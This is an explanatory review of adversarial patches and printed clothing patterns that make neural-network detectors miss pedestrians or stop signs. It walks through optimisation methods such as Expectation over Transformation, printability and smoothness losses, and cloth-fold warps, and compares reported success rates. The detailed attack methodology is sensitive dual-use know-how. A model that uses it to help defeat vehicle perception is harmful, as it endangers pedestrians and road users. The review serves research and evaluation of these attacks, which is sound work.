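# Adversarial patterns worn by pedestrians: earlier attacks on self-driving perception and the gap between digital patches and clothing

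## How a car detects pedestrians and what an attack on the detector is

A self-driving car detects the people around it mainly with neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples how to turn sensor data into a list of objects. An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer by deliberately altering an image, sometimes too slightly for a human to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Faint changes to every pixel work on digital images, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) notes that their effect fades quickly under real imaging conditions. Attacks on real cameras therefore often use an adversarial patch, a bounded image region that a computer optimises until the network makes a chosen error whenever the region is in view.

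Anyone can print a patch and carry it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) put a patch on a cardboard plate about 40 cm square, and a popular detector failed to detect the person holding it. They expected a patch printed on a T-shirt could also hide its wearer. A wearable pattern is either a patch printed on clothing or a printed texture that covers the whole garment.

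### From camera frame to brake

In each camera frame, a self-driving car's person detector draws a box around each person and gives each box a score. A tracker compares these boxes with those from earlier frames and joins the ones that seem to belong to the same person, which gives each person a position history and a speed. A prediction module uses this history to estimate the person's future positions. The planner computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of those positions, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

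In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a test system of this kind from existing parts. Its tracker used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. The planner came from Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and the speed control came from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

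Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that a detection error can therefore lead to a wrong plan and a collision. A later stage can also compensate for the error, for instance when the tracker keeps track of a person whom the detector misses for a few frames.

Many cars also carry other sensors, such as lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional point cloud from the returns, while radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed. Software can combine this data with the camera's in two ways. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the resulting boxes, for example when a lidar box projected into the camera image overlaps a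 camera box by more than a set amount.

Some driving systems don't have these separate modules. End-to-end networks go from sensor data to driving in one piece. An earlier survey, *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), reported that industry used the modular design almost everywhere and built end-to-end networks only for demonstration. That description is now dated, as *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated driving agent in which a language model interprets the camera image and its text output becomes driving commands. Another *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers to trace how sensor errors spread through a vehicle, but it excluded end-to-end driving, so its analysis applies only to modular cars.

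Whether a human can catch an error depends on the level of automation. A level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot when Shen and colleagues wrote, requires the driver to watch the road at all times. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within the conditions it was built for.

### What a detector outputs

YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, shows the workings clearly. It shrinks the input image to a grid 32 times coarser, and in each cell it makes five predictions. An image 640 pixels on a side thus gives 20 × 20 cells and 2,000 candidate boxes. Each candidate consists of

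- the position, width and height of the box;
- an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all;
- a class score for each kind of object the network knows, such as person, bus or dog.

YOLOv2 locates and classifies objects in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object and then classify what is in them.

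The software discards nearly all of the candidate boxes in two steps. It first removes every box whose score is below the confidence threshold. Many of the remaining boxes cover the same person, so the second step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it strongly.

In an invented example, a detector scores each box by multiplying its objectness by its class score, and discards boxes that score below 0.5. Two boxes cover a pedestrian. The first has an objectness of 0.90 and a person score of 0.95, which gives 0.86; the second has 0.70 and 0.90, which gives 0.63. Both pass, the merging step keeps the first, and the tracker receives one pedestrian. If the pedestrian wears a patterned shirt that lowers the objectness values to 0.48 and 0.40 but leaves the person scores unchanged, the boxes score 0.46 and 0.36. The software discards both, and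 the tracker receives nothing. With a threshold of 0.4, the first box would have passed and the tracker would still have received the pedestrian.

If the shirt had lowered only the first score, the second box would have taken its place at 0.63. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which only name what an image shows. Hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one person, and the pattern has to suppress all of them. Attacks can also target more than the scores. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch optimised to lower the confidence scores, push the boxes out of place and disrupt the merging step at the same time.

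### What the attacker wants and knows

The shirt in the example is meant for a hiding attack, which tries to make the detector miss a real person, so the car may not brake. An appearance attack tries to make the car register something that is not there, which typically makes it brake or stand still for no reason. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested such an attack by concealing a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and putting it on pedestrians' shirts. A simulated car stopped in some runs when two pedestrians walked along wearing the pattern. Most work on clothing studies hiding attacks, and readers can infer little about one type of attack from a success rate for the other.

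Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's architecture and learned weights, and can compute how to change each pixel of the pattern to lower the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, so they either query the target and observe its outputs, or optimise the pattern on a different network and hope it also works on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

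Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows about a car's detection network from what the attacker knows about the vehicle around it. They optimised their pattern on a substitute detector, which makes the attack black-box for the network, but they had partial knowledge of the system because they copied the camera settings from a public benchmark. A stranger designing a shirt would rarely have a car maker's network weights, so white-box results, which assume access to them, are best read as an upper estimate of what such a person could achieve.

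Attacks can be tested digitally or physically. In a digital test, software pastes or renders the pattern into images. In a physical test, somebody prints the pattern and films it with a real camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists what can alter the pattern between the digital file and the camera image: the printer shifts the colours, devices add noise, and light, shadow, rotation and deformation distort the pattern further. On clothing, the pattern also bends and turns with the wearer's body. Digital tests are cheap, repeatable and more common. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, most tested attacks on stored data or in simulation, and only some tested them physically.

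### How researchers count success

The literature uses several measures, and they do not agree with one another.

*Recall* is the share of the people present that the detector finds at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, Thys and colleagues measured a recall of 100% on clean images, 87% when software pasted a patch of random noise onto each person, and 26% with their best adversarial patch. The clean figure is 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own boxes as the truth. The noise patch is a useful control because it shows that covering part of the body lowers recall by 13 points even without an adversarial pattern.

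*Average precision* (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds in one number. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. In digital tests by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 on clean images, 48.0 with a plain grey patch and 10.7 with a patch optimised against that detector.

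*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test frames in which the attack causes the intended error. It is the easiest measure to understand, but also the one that depends most on how researchers define success. Wu and colleagues counted a frame as a success if no box appeared on the person, a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. Their printed shirts appeared more effective by AP than by success rate, because a detector that still found the wearer tended to return several fragmented boxes. AP penalises these fragments, even though a car might well brake for them.

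Other groups count a person as found only if the detector's box overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. They measure this overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) set the IoU threshold at 0.5. Because the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the confidence threshold, they averaged ASR over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

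A year later several members of the same group showed how much hangs on the 0.5. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, recounted older patterns in a digital test against Faster R-CNN, changing only the overlap that a box needs to count as a detection:

| Pattern on the clothes | ASR at IoU 0.5 | at 0.3 | at 0.1 | at 0.01 |
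|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues, tiled | 85.97% | 75.80% | 72.27% | 69.33% |
| Texture from the 2022 paper | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| Camouflage texture from the 2023 paper | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

The 2022 texture performs best in the first column but barely works in the last, because the detector nearly always placed some box on the wearer, even if it was the wrong size or in the wrong place. A surveillance statistic may count such a box as a miss. But a planner that receives a badly fitting box labelled "person" in the middle of the road still has something to avoid, so the results at lower overlap values are more relevant to driving.

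Interpreting an ASR also requires the clean detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector finds the target without any attack. Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m and reported an ASR of 71.2% for one attack on YOLOv2. But the detector never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Its average miss rate for that sign over the same nine distance ranges was about 66%, so the attack accounts for about five percentage points of the 71.2%.

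### From surveillance cameras to cars

Researchers designed most worn patterns with surveillance in mind. Thys and colleagues described an intruder evading a security camera and interpreted their recall figures in terms of missed alarms. The 2022 texture paper also discusses security systems. The more recent *VFACamou* (2026), on camouflage clothing, lists both surveillance and autonomous driving as uses of pedestrian detection. An intruder benefits from going undetected, but a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect is the person most likely to be hurt, and may have bought the shirt only to avoid cameras.

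The test conditions differ more from those on the road. In the 2022 study, the camera stayed still, 2 m from a person turning slowly on the spot. In the 2023 study, the standard distance was 3 m. A car moves, so the pattern changes in size and angle from frame to frame, and the car has to detect the pedestrian while it can still stop. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at around 15 m for 30 mph (48 km/h) and at 45 m for speeds above 50 mph. A car may also have lidar or radar, which do not detect printed colours the way a camera does.

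Security systems and cars differ most in what happens after detection. If a security system raises an alarm for each person detected, the detector's output almost determines the outcome, so recall measures what matters. A car's braking decision depends on many frames and often on several sensors. Researchers therefore separate component-level effects, measured on the detector's output alone, from system-level effects, measured on what the whole vehicle does. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves. An attack can have a component-level effect but no system-level effect. None of the earlier stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues selected from the literature made their simulated car run the sign, but a new attack they designed around the whole driving system raised the violation rate by around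 70%.

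## From road signs to people: how a printable patch is optimised

Stop signs were the usual target of early physical attacks on driving perception. They are flat, rigid and almost identical, and a car that misses one may enter a junction without stopping. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The stickers resembled graffiti, which most people expect on street signs and ignore. In photographs from fifteen fixed positions, 1.5 to 12 m from the sign, the network made the intended error every time. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The network read the unaltered sign correctly in every comparison image, so the errors came from the stickers.

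However, this network was a small classifier that the researchers had trained on 17 types of US sign, and they had to cut the sign out of each image first. When they cropped the images less carefully, the attack's average success rate fell to 70%. A car has to detect the sign itself, and detectors proved harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used the same research group's data and found that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised the signs that had misled the classifier.

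Within a year, two groups had optimised patterns against detectors directly. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested a full-size poster laid over a stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, both optimised against YOLOv2. They filmed starting 9 m away and stopped when the sign left the picture. YOLOv2 found no stop sign in 85.6% of indoor frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames with the poster, and in 85.0% and 63.5% with the stickers. These rates include any frames in which YOLOv2 would also have missed a clean sign. In an appearance attack, with stickers on a wall and a cupboard, YOLOv2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

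Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image. A moving sign falls into different cells of YOLOv2's grid, so a pattern has to work in all of them. The group therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with altered stop signs. As a control, they placed a real stop sign beside an altered one in a car park, then drove towards both at 5 to 15 mph. They designed one altered sign to be detected as a person. Over 405 frames, the detector found the real sign every time. It labelled this altered sign a person in 190 frames and a stop sign in one, and found nothing there in the other 214. Indoors, it labelled the same sign a person in 13 of 15 photographs, but did so in only 2 of 15 with a fainter version of the pattern, so the attack depended on a conspicuous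 print. Even the conspicuous sign failed in the most oblique view, because Chen and colleagues had not simulated such views during the optimisation. Both groups tested a detector by itself, so their results do not show whether a car would have failed to stop.

Attackers can also alter the road or the light. A road-surface patch is a pattern on the asphalt, typically meant to mislead the network that locates the lane so that the car steers off course. In a projection attack, a projector or laser casts the pattern onto an object. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes projection attacks as controllable and hard to notice, since nobody has to touch the object, but sensitive to ambient light. Sunlight can wash out a projected pattern but not a printed one.

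### Why a person is harder to hide than a sign

The geometry of attacking a flat sign is simple. Once software has located four points of the sign in an image, it can calculate where every other point will appear, including those on a sticker. Four points are not enough for a torso, because it is curved and its clothing folds.

Thys and colleagues list further differences between signs and people. Stop signs share one shape and colour, whereas people vary in clothing, skin colour, size and posture. Signs mostly stand at the roadside, but people appear against almost any background. A person may face towards the camera or away from it, and the body has no consistent spot for a patch. An attacker can also cover a whole sign, while the patches that Wu and colleagues tested on people left the face, hands and legs visible, which a detector can still use.

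### Optimising for many conditions at once

An ordinary digital attack adjusts an image until the network makes an error on that exact image. A slight change of angle or light often undoes the effect. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore built such changes into the optimisation. They called the method Expectation over Transformation (EoT). For a patch on a person, it can be written as

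$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(x\oplus t(P))\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $x$ is an image from a collection $X$, and $f$ is the detector. The attacker chooses a set $T$ of possible changes to the patch, and $t$ is one drawn at random, such as a small rotation combined with dimmer light. The expression $x\oplus t(P)$ means the image with the changed patch pasted onto it. The loss $L$ is high when the detector still finds the person. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average loss over random draws of $x$ and $t$, and $\arg\min$ gives the patch for which that average is lowest.

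No computer can try every possible change, so at each step the software draws a small random batch, works out its average loss, and shifts the patch's pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction, it needs the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Every operation between the patch and the score, including rotating and pasting, must allow this calculation.

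An invented example shows what averaging does. Three patterns lower a detector's score for their wearer in three conditions, and the detector discards boxes that score below 0.5:

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Turned slightly | In shadow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

An attack optimised only for the frontal view would rank pattern A above pattern B, although A fails as soon as the wearer turns. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) ranks patterns by their average loss across conditions, which puts B above A. But it ranks pattern C above both, even though C fails in shadow, where B would have worked. A pattern with a low average loss can therefore still fail completely in one condition.

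Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D-printed objects, including a turtle whose surface pattern was meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many sides, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended result, in 59 of 100 photographs. In simulation, patterns on flat images worked in 96.4% of random views on average, and patterns on 3D objects in 83.4%. Part of that difference may be because the 3D objects could turn in any direction, while the flat images rotated only slightly.

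EoT gives no guarantee for conditions outside $T$. A wider range of conditions requires a stronger change to the object's surface, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. Before printing, the attacker has to guess how the pattern will appear in the camera's images.

### The patch of Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé

Thys and colleagues applied this approach to people. Their software repeated the following steps on photographs of pedestrians:

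1. The target detector, YOLOv2, draws a box around each person.
2. The software rotates and resizes the current patch at random, varies its brightness and contrast, adds noise, and pastes it at a fixed position relative to each box.
3. YOLOv2 processes the altered images, and the software reads the scores of the people it still detects.
4. The software computes how each pixel of the patch affected those scores and changes the pixels to lower them.

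The patch starts out as random values. Only its pixels change, while the detector's weights stay as they are.

YOLOv2 supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs. An attacker could therefore optimise a patch on footage from the place where they intend to use it, and the researchers expected this patch to work better there than a general one. Their tests used INRIA, which shows mostly full-length pedestrians. They avoided larger collections such as COCO, in which even a lone hand can count as a person, because the patch would have had no consistent position.

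The group compared three quantities to minimise: the person score, the objectness score and the product of the two. The table gives recall at the threshold of 0.4, which they took from the point where the precision–recall curve for clean images crosses the diagonal:

| What the software pasted onto each person | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Patch that minimises the person score | 77.58% |
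| Patch that minimises the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Patch that minimises the objectness score | 26.46% |

Lowering the person score alone did little more than random noise. It tended to make the detector label the person as some other object, but the detector still drew a box around them. One of the patches that minimised the product of the person and objectness scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. The researchers pointed out that such a patch would transfer poorly to a detector that had not been trained on the class "teddy bear". Lowering objectness avoids this problem because that score does not depend on any particular class.

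All of these figures come from digital tests, in which software pasted the patches onto INRIA test images with the same kinds of random change used during optimisation. The test conditions therefore matched the attacker's assumptions, yet the patch still often failed when it was not centred on the person. In the physical test, people held the cardboard patch in front of a camera. The researchers judged that it worked quite well as long as the holder kept it in the right position, but they did not measure a success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) that a patch made with the original researchers' code and worn on a T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

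### The three parts of the loss

A patch that only had to lower scores could consist of fine speckle in colours that no printer can produce. Thys and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L=L_{obj}+\beta L_{tv}+\alpha L_{nps}$$

The first term, $L_{obj}$, is the highest objectness score in the image, and lowering it hides the person. Each optimisation step aims to lower the score of whichever box currently scores highest, so the target can change from one step to the next.

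Wu and colleagues instead lowered all the boxes at once. Their detectors' raw scores $S_i$ are positive where the network registers an object and negative where it does not, and for a single image the loss is

$$L_{obj}=\sum_i \max(S_i+1,\ 0)^2$$

A box with a score of 0.5 adds 2.25 to this sum, a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, and a box at −1 or lower adds nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on boxes that could still pass the threshold rather than those already far below it.

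The second term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If $a$ is a pixel's difference from the one below it and $b$ its difference from the one to its right, then

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{\text{all pixels}}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

The total variation penalty is zero for a uniform grey patch and high for random speckle. It favours smooth patches because a camera can't capture abrupt differences between tiny neighbouring dots. In their 2018 work on stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues first used a different penalty, which produced heavily pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. Switching to total variation made the attack work from farther away.

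Wu and colleagues needed the smoothness term for a second reason. Their software shrinks the patch when pasting it onto a person, so some pixels of the full-size patch hardly ever reach the image, and the detector's scores provide no information on how to change them. The smoothness term keeps these pixels close in colour to their neighbours. They kept its weight small to avoid visibly distorting the patch.

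The third term is the non-printability score. It compares each pixel $p$ of the patch with a list $C$ of colours that a printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

A pixel whose colour is on the list adds nothing. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of printability and smoothness relative to hiding the person, and Thys and colleagues chose them by experiment. If either factor is too large, the patch prints well but doesn't hide the person.

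### What printing does to colour

In the 2018 study, Eykholt and colleagues describe two ways in which printing alters colours. A printer covers a narrower range of colours than a screen, so it cannot produce some of the colours in the file, and it reproduces many of the others inaccurately. The non-printability score steers the patch away from colours that the printer cannot produce. But during optimisation the detector still receives the colours in the file, even if the print will look different.

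Xu and colleagues replaced the penalty with a prediction of how each colour would print. They printed a palette on a T-shirt, collected 960 pairs of digital colours and their printed counterparts, and fitted a quadratic function to the pairs. The software applies this function to the patch before pasting it, so the detector scores the patch in its predicted printed colours. If a bright green prints as a dull olive, for example, the penalty would discourage the green, but the function lets the optimisation keep it if the olive lowers the detector's score.

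The researchers made the change because a suitable weight for the penalty is hard to find, and because the penalty is not smooth, which makes the optimisation harder. However, a map is based on the printer, fabric and camera that produced the colour pairs and may be wrong for others. The researchers' success rates come from shirts that combined the map with other changes, so the map's own contribution is unclear.

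Athalye and colleagues could not rely on a fixed colour map because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next. They treated the colour error as another random change within EoT, so that the pattern had to work across a range of possible colour shifts. However, they thought a more exact model of the printer's colours would have let them use a less visible pattern.

### Posters compared with clothes

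Wu and colleagues took measurements that the demonstration with the cardboard patch had not. They photographed people holding ten posters at fifteen places, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. Including controls, they took 630 photographs. The optimised posters beat the baselines on average precision and success rate. The baselines included a blank white poster and a detail from a Seurat painting that looks much like the patch optimised against YOLOv2.

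The most informative control was the same YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It performed poorly, although it covered just as much of the body with the same colours. Besides blocking the view of the torso, the patch must therefore exploit something specific that the detector has learned about upright images.

The posters can also be used to test EoT, because one of them was optimised without random changes beyond resizing. The YOLOv2 poster made with random changes did better on average precision, but its advantage was smaller when the researchers counted successes. Random changes helped in these photographs, though less than their use in nearly every published method would suggest.

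For the clothing test, the group printed patterns on shirts and took 360 photographs at ten places, from two distances and from the front and back, again with controls. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 in about 50% of photographs. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. The places and patterns differed from those in the poster test, so the two tests are only roughly comparable.

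However, the FCOS detector, which looks for the centre of each object, was the most vulnerable of all to the posters but quite robust against the clothes. The researchers suggest this is because shirts look more like the clothing in its training images. The posters may also have hidden the middle of the body, which FCOS relies on, although the plain baseline posters did not fool it. Testing a pattern on a card or poster held in front of the chest can therefore be misleading about its effect on clothing.

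Both posters and clothes worked less well than digital patches. To find out why, the researchers made what they called paper dolls. They printed 20 photographs from COCO, laid printed patches on them and photographed the result. This removed the living body, the cloth and the outdoor light as possible causes, leaving only the printing and the camera. The patches did only slightly better than on the posters. Because the prints looked faithful, the researchers attributed most of the loss to the camera's limited pixels, image processing and compression. That conclusion rests on a small sample and on their judgement of the prints. If it is right, better colour reproduction alone would recover only a small part of the effect.

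### How realistic rendering changes the result

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) examined how far simple digital tests can mislead. They collected 14,651 road signs from street photographs. For each sign, their software estimated the tilt from the outline and the lighting from the colours, and applied both to the patch before pasting it on. To match the lighting, it multiplied every pixel value by a contrast factor and added a brightness value, both set separately for each sign. To choose their rendering methods, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch, and kept the methods whose output came closest to the photographs.

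For comparison they built a synthetic test of the kind common in earlier work, with a standard drawing of a sign, turned by up to 15°, on a random background. They then optimised and tested patches in both settings, with full knowledge of the detector. An attack counted as a success if the detector missed or misnamed a sign that it had detected without the patch. The table gives the average success rates for three detectors, with YOLOF and DINO alongside Faster R-CNN:

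| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN: synthetic / realistic | YOLOF: synthetic / realistic | DINO: synthetic / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 25 × 50 cm | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 25 × 50 cm | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The smallest patch's success rate fell by roughly half or more in the realistic test. The drop was smaller for the largest patches, which cover much of the sign and are close in size to those in the early stop-sign attacks. Those attacks may have done so well because their patches were so large. In a version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the smallest patch raised the share of missed signs by only 11 to 18 percentage points.

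Subtracting a fixed amount from synthetic results would not correct them, because the attack often did best on different types of sign in the synthetic and realistic tests. Simple simulations may therefore rank attacks or targets wrongly, as well as overstate how well the attacks work.

When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step but kept the correct tilt, the success rate rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Without the lighting step, a patch can be far brighter than the rest of a shaded sign, which gives the attack contrast that a printed patch would not have. Simplifying the tilt had a smaller effect. Adding random colour shifts and noise to the optimisation barely changed the results.

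Thys and colleagues ran the simpler kind of test on INRIA. Their software varied the patch's brightness at random instead of matching it to the light in each photograph, so the 26.46% recall they report probably overstates how well a printed patch would work. REAP can't be used to estimate by how much, because it covers only signs. It is also a digital test, and its main results don't account for printing errors.

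*AdvReal* (2025) adds realistic lighting to the optimisation of patterns for clothing. Part of its software pastes the patch onto photographs of people, much as in the 2019 work. Another part wraps the patch around 3D models of clothed people, simulates folds in the cloth, and adjusts brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. Each update of the patch uses results from both parts. In physical tests against YOLOv12, a much newer detector than YOLOv2, the resulting patterns had an average success rate of 70.13%, compared with 21.65% for an earlier patch method called T-SEA and 19.70% for the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues. *AdvReal* treats both light and cloth differently from the older methods, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

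## Cloth and posture: what folding does to a printed pattern

Thys and colleagues believed they could turn their cardboard patch into a T-shirt print by adding "a sophisticated clothing simulation". Their software rotated the patch, resized it and changed its brightness, which is enough for cardboard because it stays flat. Rotation and scaling keep the patch's shape, and a change in perspective can make a square lopsided but leaves its edges straight.

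On a shirt, a straight line curves around the ribs, kinks at a crease and may vanish into a fold. The left half of the print can shrink while the right half stretches, and no single rotation or tilt describes both. Optimising a pattern using only changes that keep it flat therefore does not test it in the shapes it takes on a moving body.

### The checkerboard shirt

Xu and colleagues measured how a T-shirt deforms by printing a checkerboard on one and filming people moving around in it. Camera-calibration software found the corners where the squares meet, up to 128 per frame. Each corner is a fixed point on the cloth, so comparing its position in two frames shows how that piece of cloth moved.

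In most frames the software found every corner and matched them by their order in the grid. When some were missing, the group used four hand-marked points on the shirt to bring both frames into the same coordinates. The software then paired each corner with the nearest one in the other frame and ignored pairs that lay too far apart. The matched corners are called control points.

To estimate how the cloth between the control points moved, the group used a thin plate spline (TPS), a smooth warp that passes through a set of given points while bending as little as possible. The name comes from a thin sheet of metal, which resists bending in a similar way. For a point at horizontal position $\phi$ and vertical position $\psi$, the displacement in one direction is

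$$\Delta(\phi,\psi)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(r_i),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from the point to control point $i$, and $n$ is the number of control points. The first three terms shift, stretch, turn or slant the shirt as a whole. The sum adds the bending, and each control point's contribution depends on its distance and its weight $c_i$. The software solves a set of linear equations for each direction, horizontal and vertical, to find the values that reproduce the measured displacements. Using all 128 corners as control points gives 131 values per direction.

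If the shirt only moves sideways, all the weights are zero. But if a crease pulls one corner six pixels to the left while its neighbours stay in place, the first three terms can't reproduce the movement, so the sum has to. A smooth warp can only squeeze or stretch the pattern, so it can't remove a strip that has disappeared behind a fold.

During optimisation, the software deforms the pattern the way real bodies deformed the checkerboard, predicts the pattern's printed colours, applies the usual random changes and places the result over the shirt in the video frame.

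### How much the warp added

The group filmed 40 videos (2,003 frames) of people in the checkerboard shirt. They optimised the pattern on 30 of these videos and kept the other 10 for the digital test. For the physical test, they filmed another 24 videos (928 frames) in which two or three people walked together and one wore the printed pattern.

The attack targeted YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.7, at which both detected more than 97% of people in normal clothing. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and also found the person in ordinary clothes, so frames too blurred for it to find anyone did not count as successes. The high threshold made the attack easier, because a box scoring 0.6 counted as a miss but would have counted as a detection at the 0.4 threshold that Thys and colleagues used.

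| Shirt | YOLOv2: digital / physical | Faster R-CNN: digital / physical |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made with the 2019 code | 24% / 18% | 22% / 14% |
| New pattern, without the warp | 48% / 37% | 34% / 26% |
| New pattern, with the warp | 74% / 57% | 61% / 47% |

The second and third shirts differ only in the warp, which added 26 percentage points digitally and 20 physically on YOLOv2. The second shirt improved on the first by almost as much, but neither accounts for folds, so that gain must come from the group's other changes, such as the colour prediction and a different loss.

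All three shirts kept about three quarters of their digital success against YOLOv2 when filmed. The warp made the pattern more effective in both the digital and filmed tests but did not reduce the share of success lost between them. This makes sense because the digital test already included measured folds. The remaining loss probably comes from printing, light, the camera, and folds that a smooth warp can't describe.

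A change that improves a pattern's digital success can reduce its physical success. When Xu and colleagues gave the smoothness term less weight, digital success rose from 74% to 82%, but physical success fell from 57% to 51%. They suggest that the camera did not capture the sharper details well.

Success also varied with where the shirts were filmed. Against YOLOv2, the shirt with the warp succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% in new places with new people. The shirt without it succeeded in 39%, 36% and 34%. The warp added 25 points indoors but only 11 outdoors, where the group attributed the lower success to changing light. Outdoor filming is the closest of these conditions to a road, and the attack failed there in more than half of the frames.

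### Crouching, sitting and running

The group then filmed five new people in different postures, with the camera 1 to 2 m away and pointing straight at them. They also filmed in three busy places. All of these results are for YOLOv2:

| Condition | Without the warp | With the warp |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |
| Running on the spot | 52% | 63% |
| Office | 69% | 73% |
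| Car park | 53% | 65% |
| Crossroads | 51% | 54% |

The warp nearly doubled the success rate for crouching but hardly helped with sitting, because a seated body hides part of the print, which no warp can restore. The success rate for running should not be applied to someone running across a road, because the people tested stayed in one place and faced the camera.

In the busy places, the shirt without the warp succeeded in 51% to 69% of frames, compared with 37% in the main test. Other filming conditions can therefore matter at least as much as modelling the folds. The wearer's angle and distance are two likely examples, since even the shirt with the warp worked well only within about 20° and 4 m.

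### Measured folds and random folds

Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about thin plate splines. They warped their patch at random to imitate crumpled fabric, and the printed shirt performed worse than shirts made without the warp. The patch was already weaker in digital tests, so they concluded that the warps had made it harder to optimise.

Both results can be right. Random warps may include many shapes that a worn shirt never takes, and a pattern that has to work across a wider range of conditions is usually weaker in each of them. Xu and colleagues used a checkerboard to limit their warps to shapes that occurred. They also filmed people walking, whereas Wu and colleagues took still photographs, which may have involved less folding. Neither group tried the other's warps, so this explanation remains untested. Thin plate splines stayed in use, and *A Single Set of Adversarial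 Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes them as an addition to Expectation over Transformation that makes worn patterns more robust.

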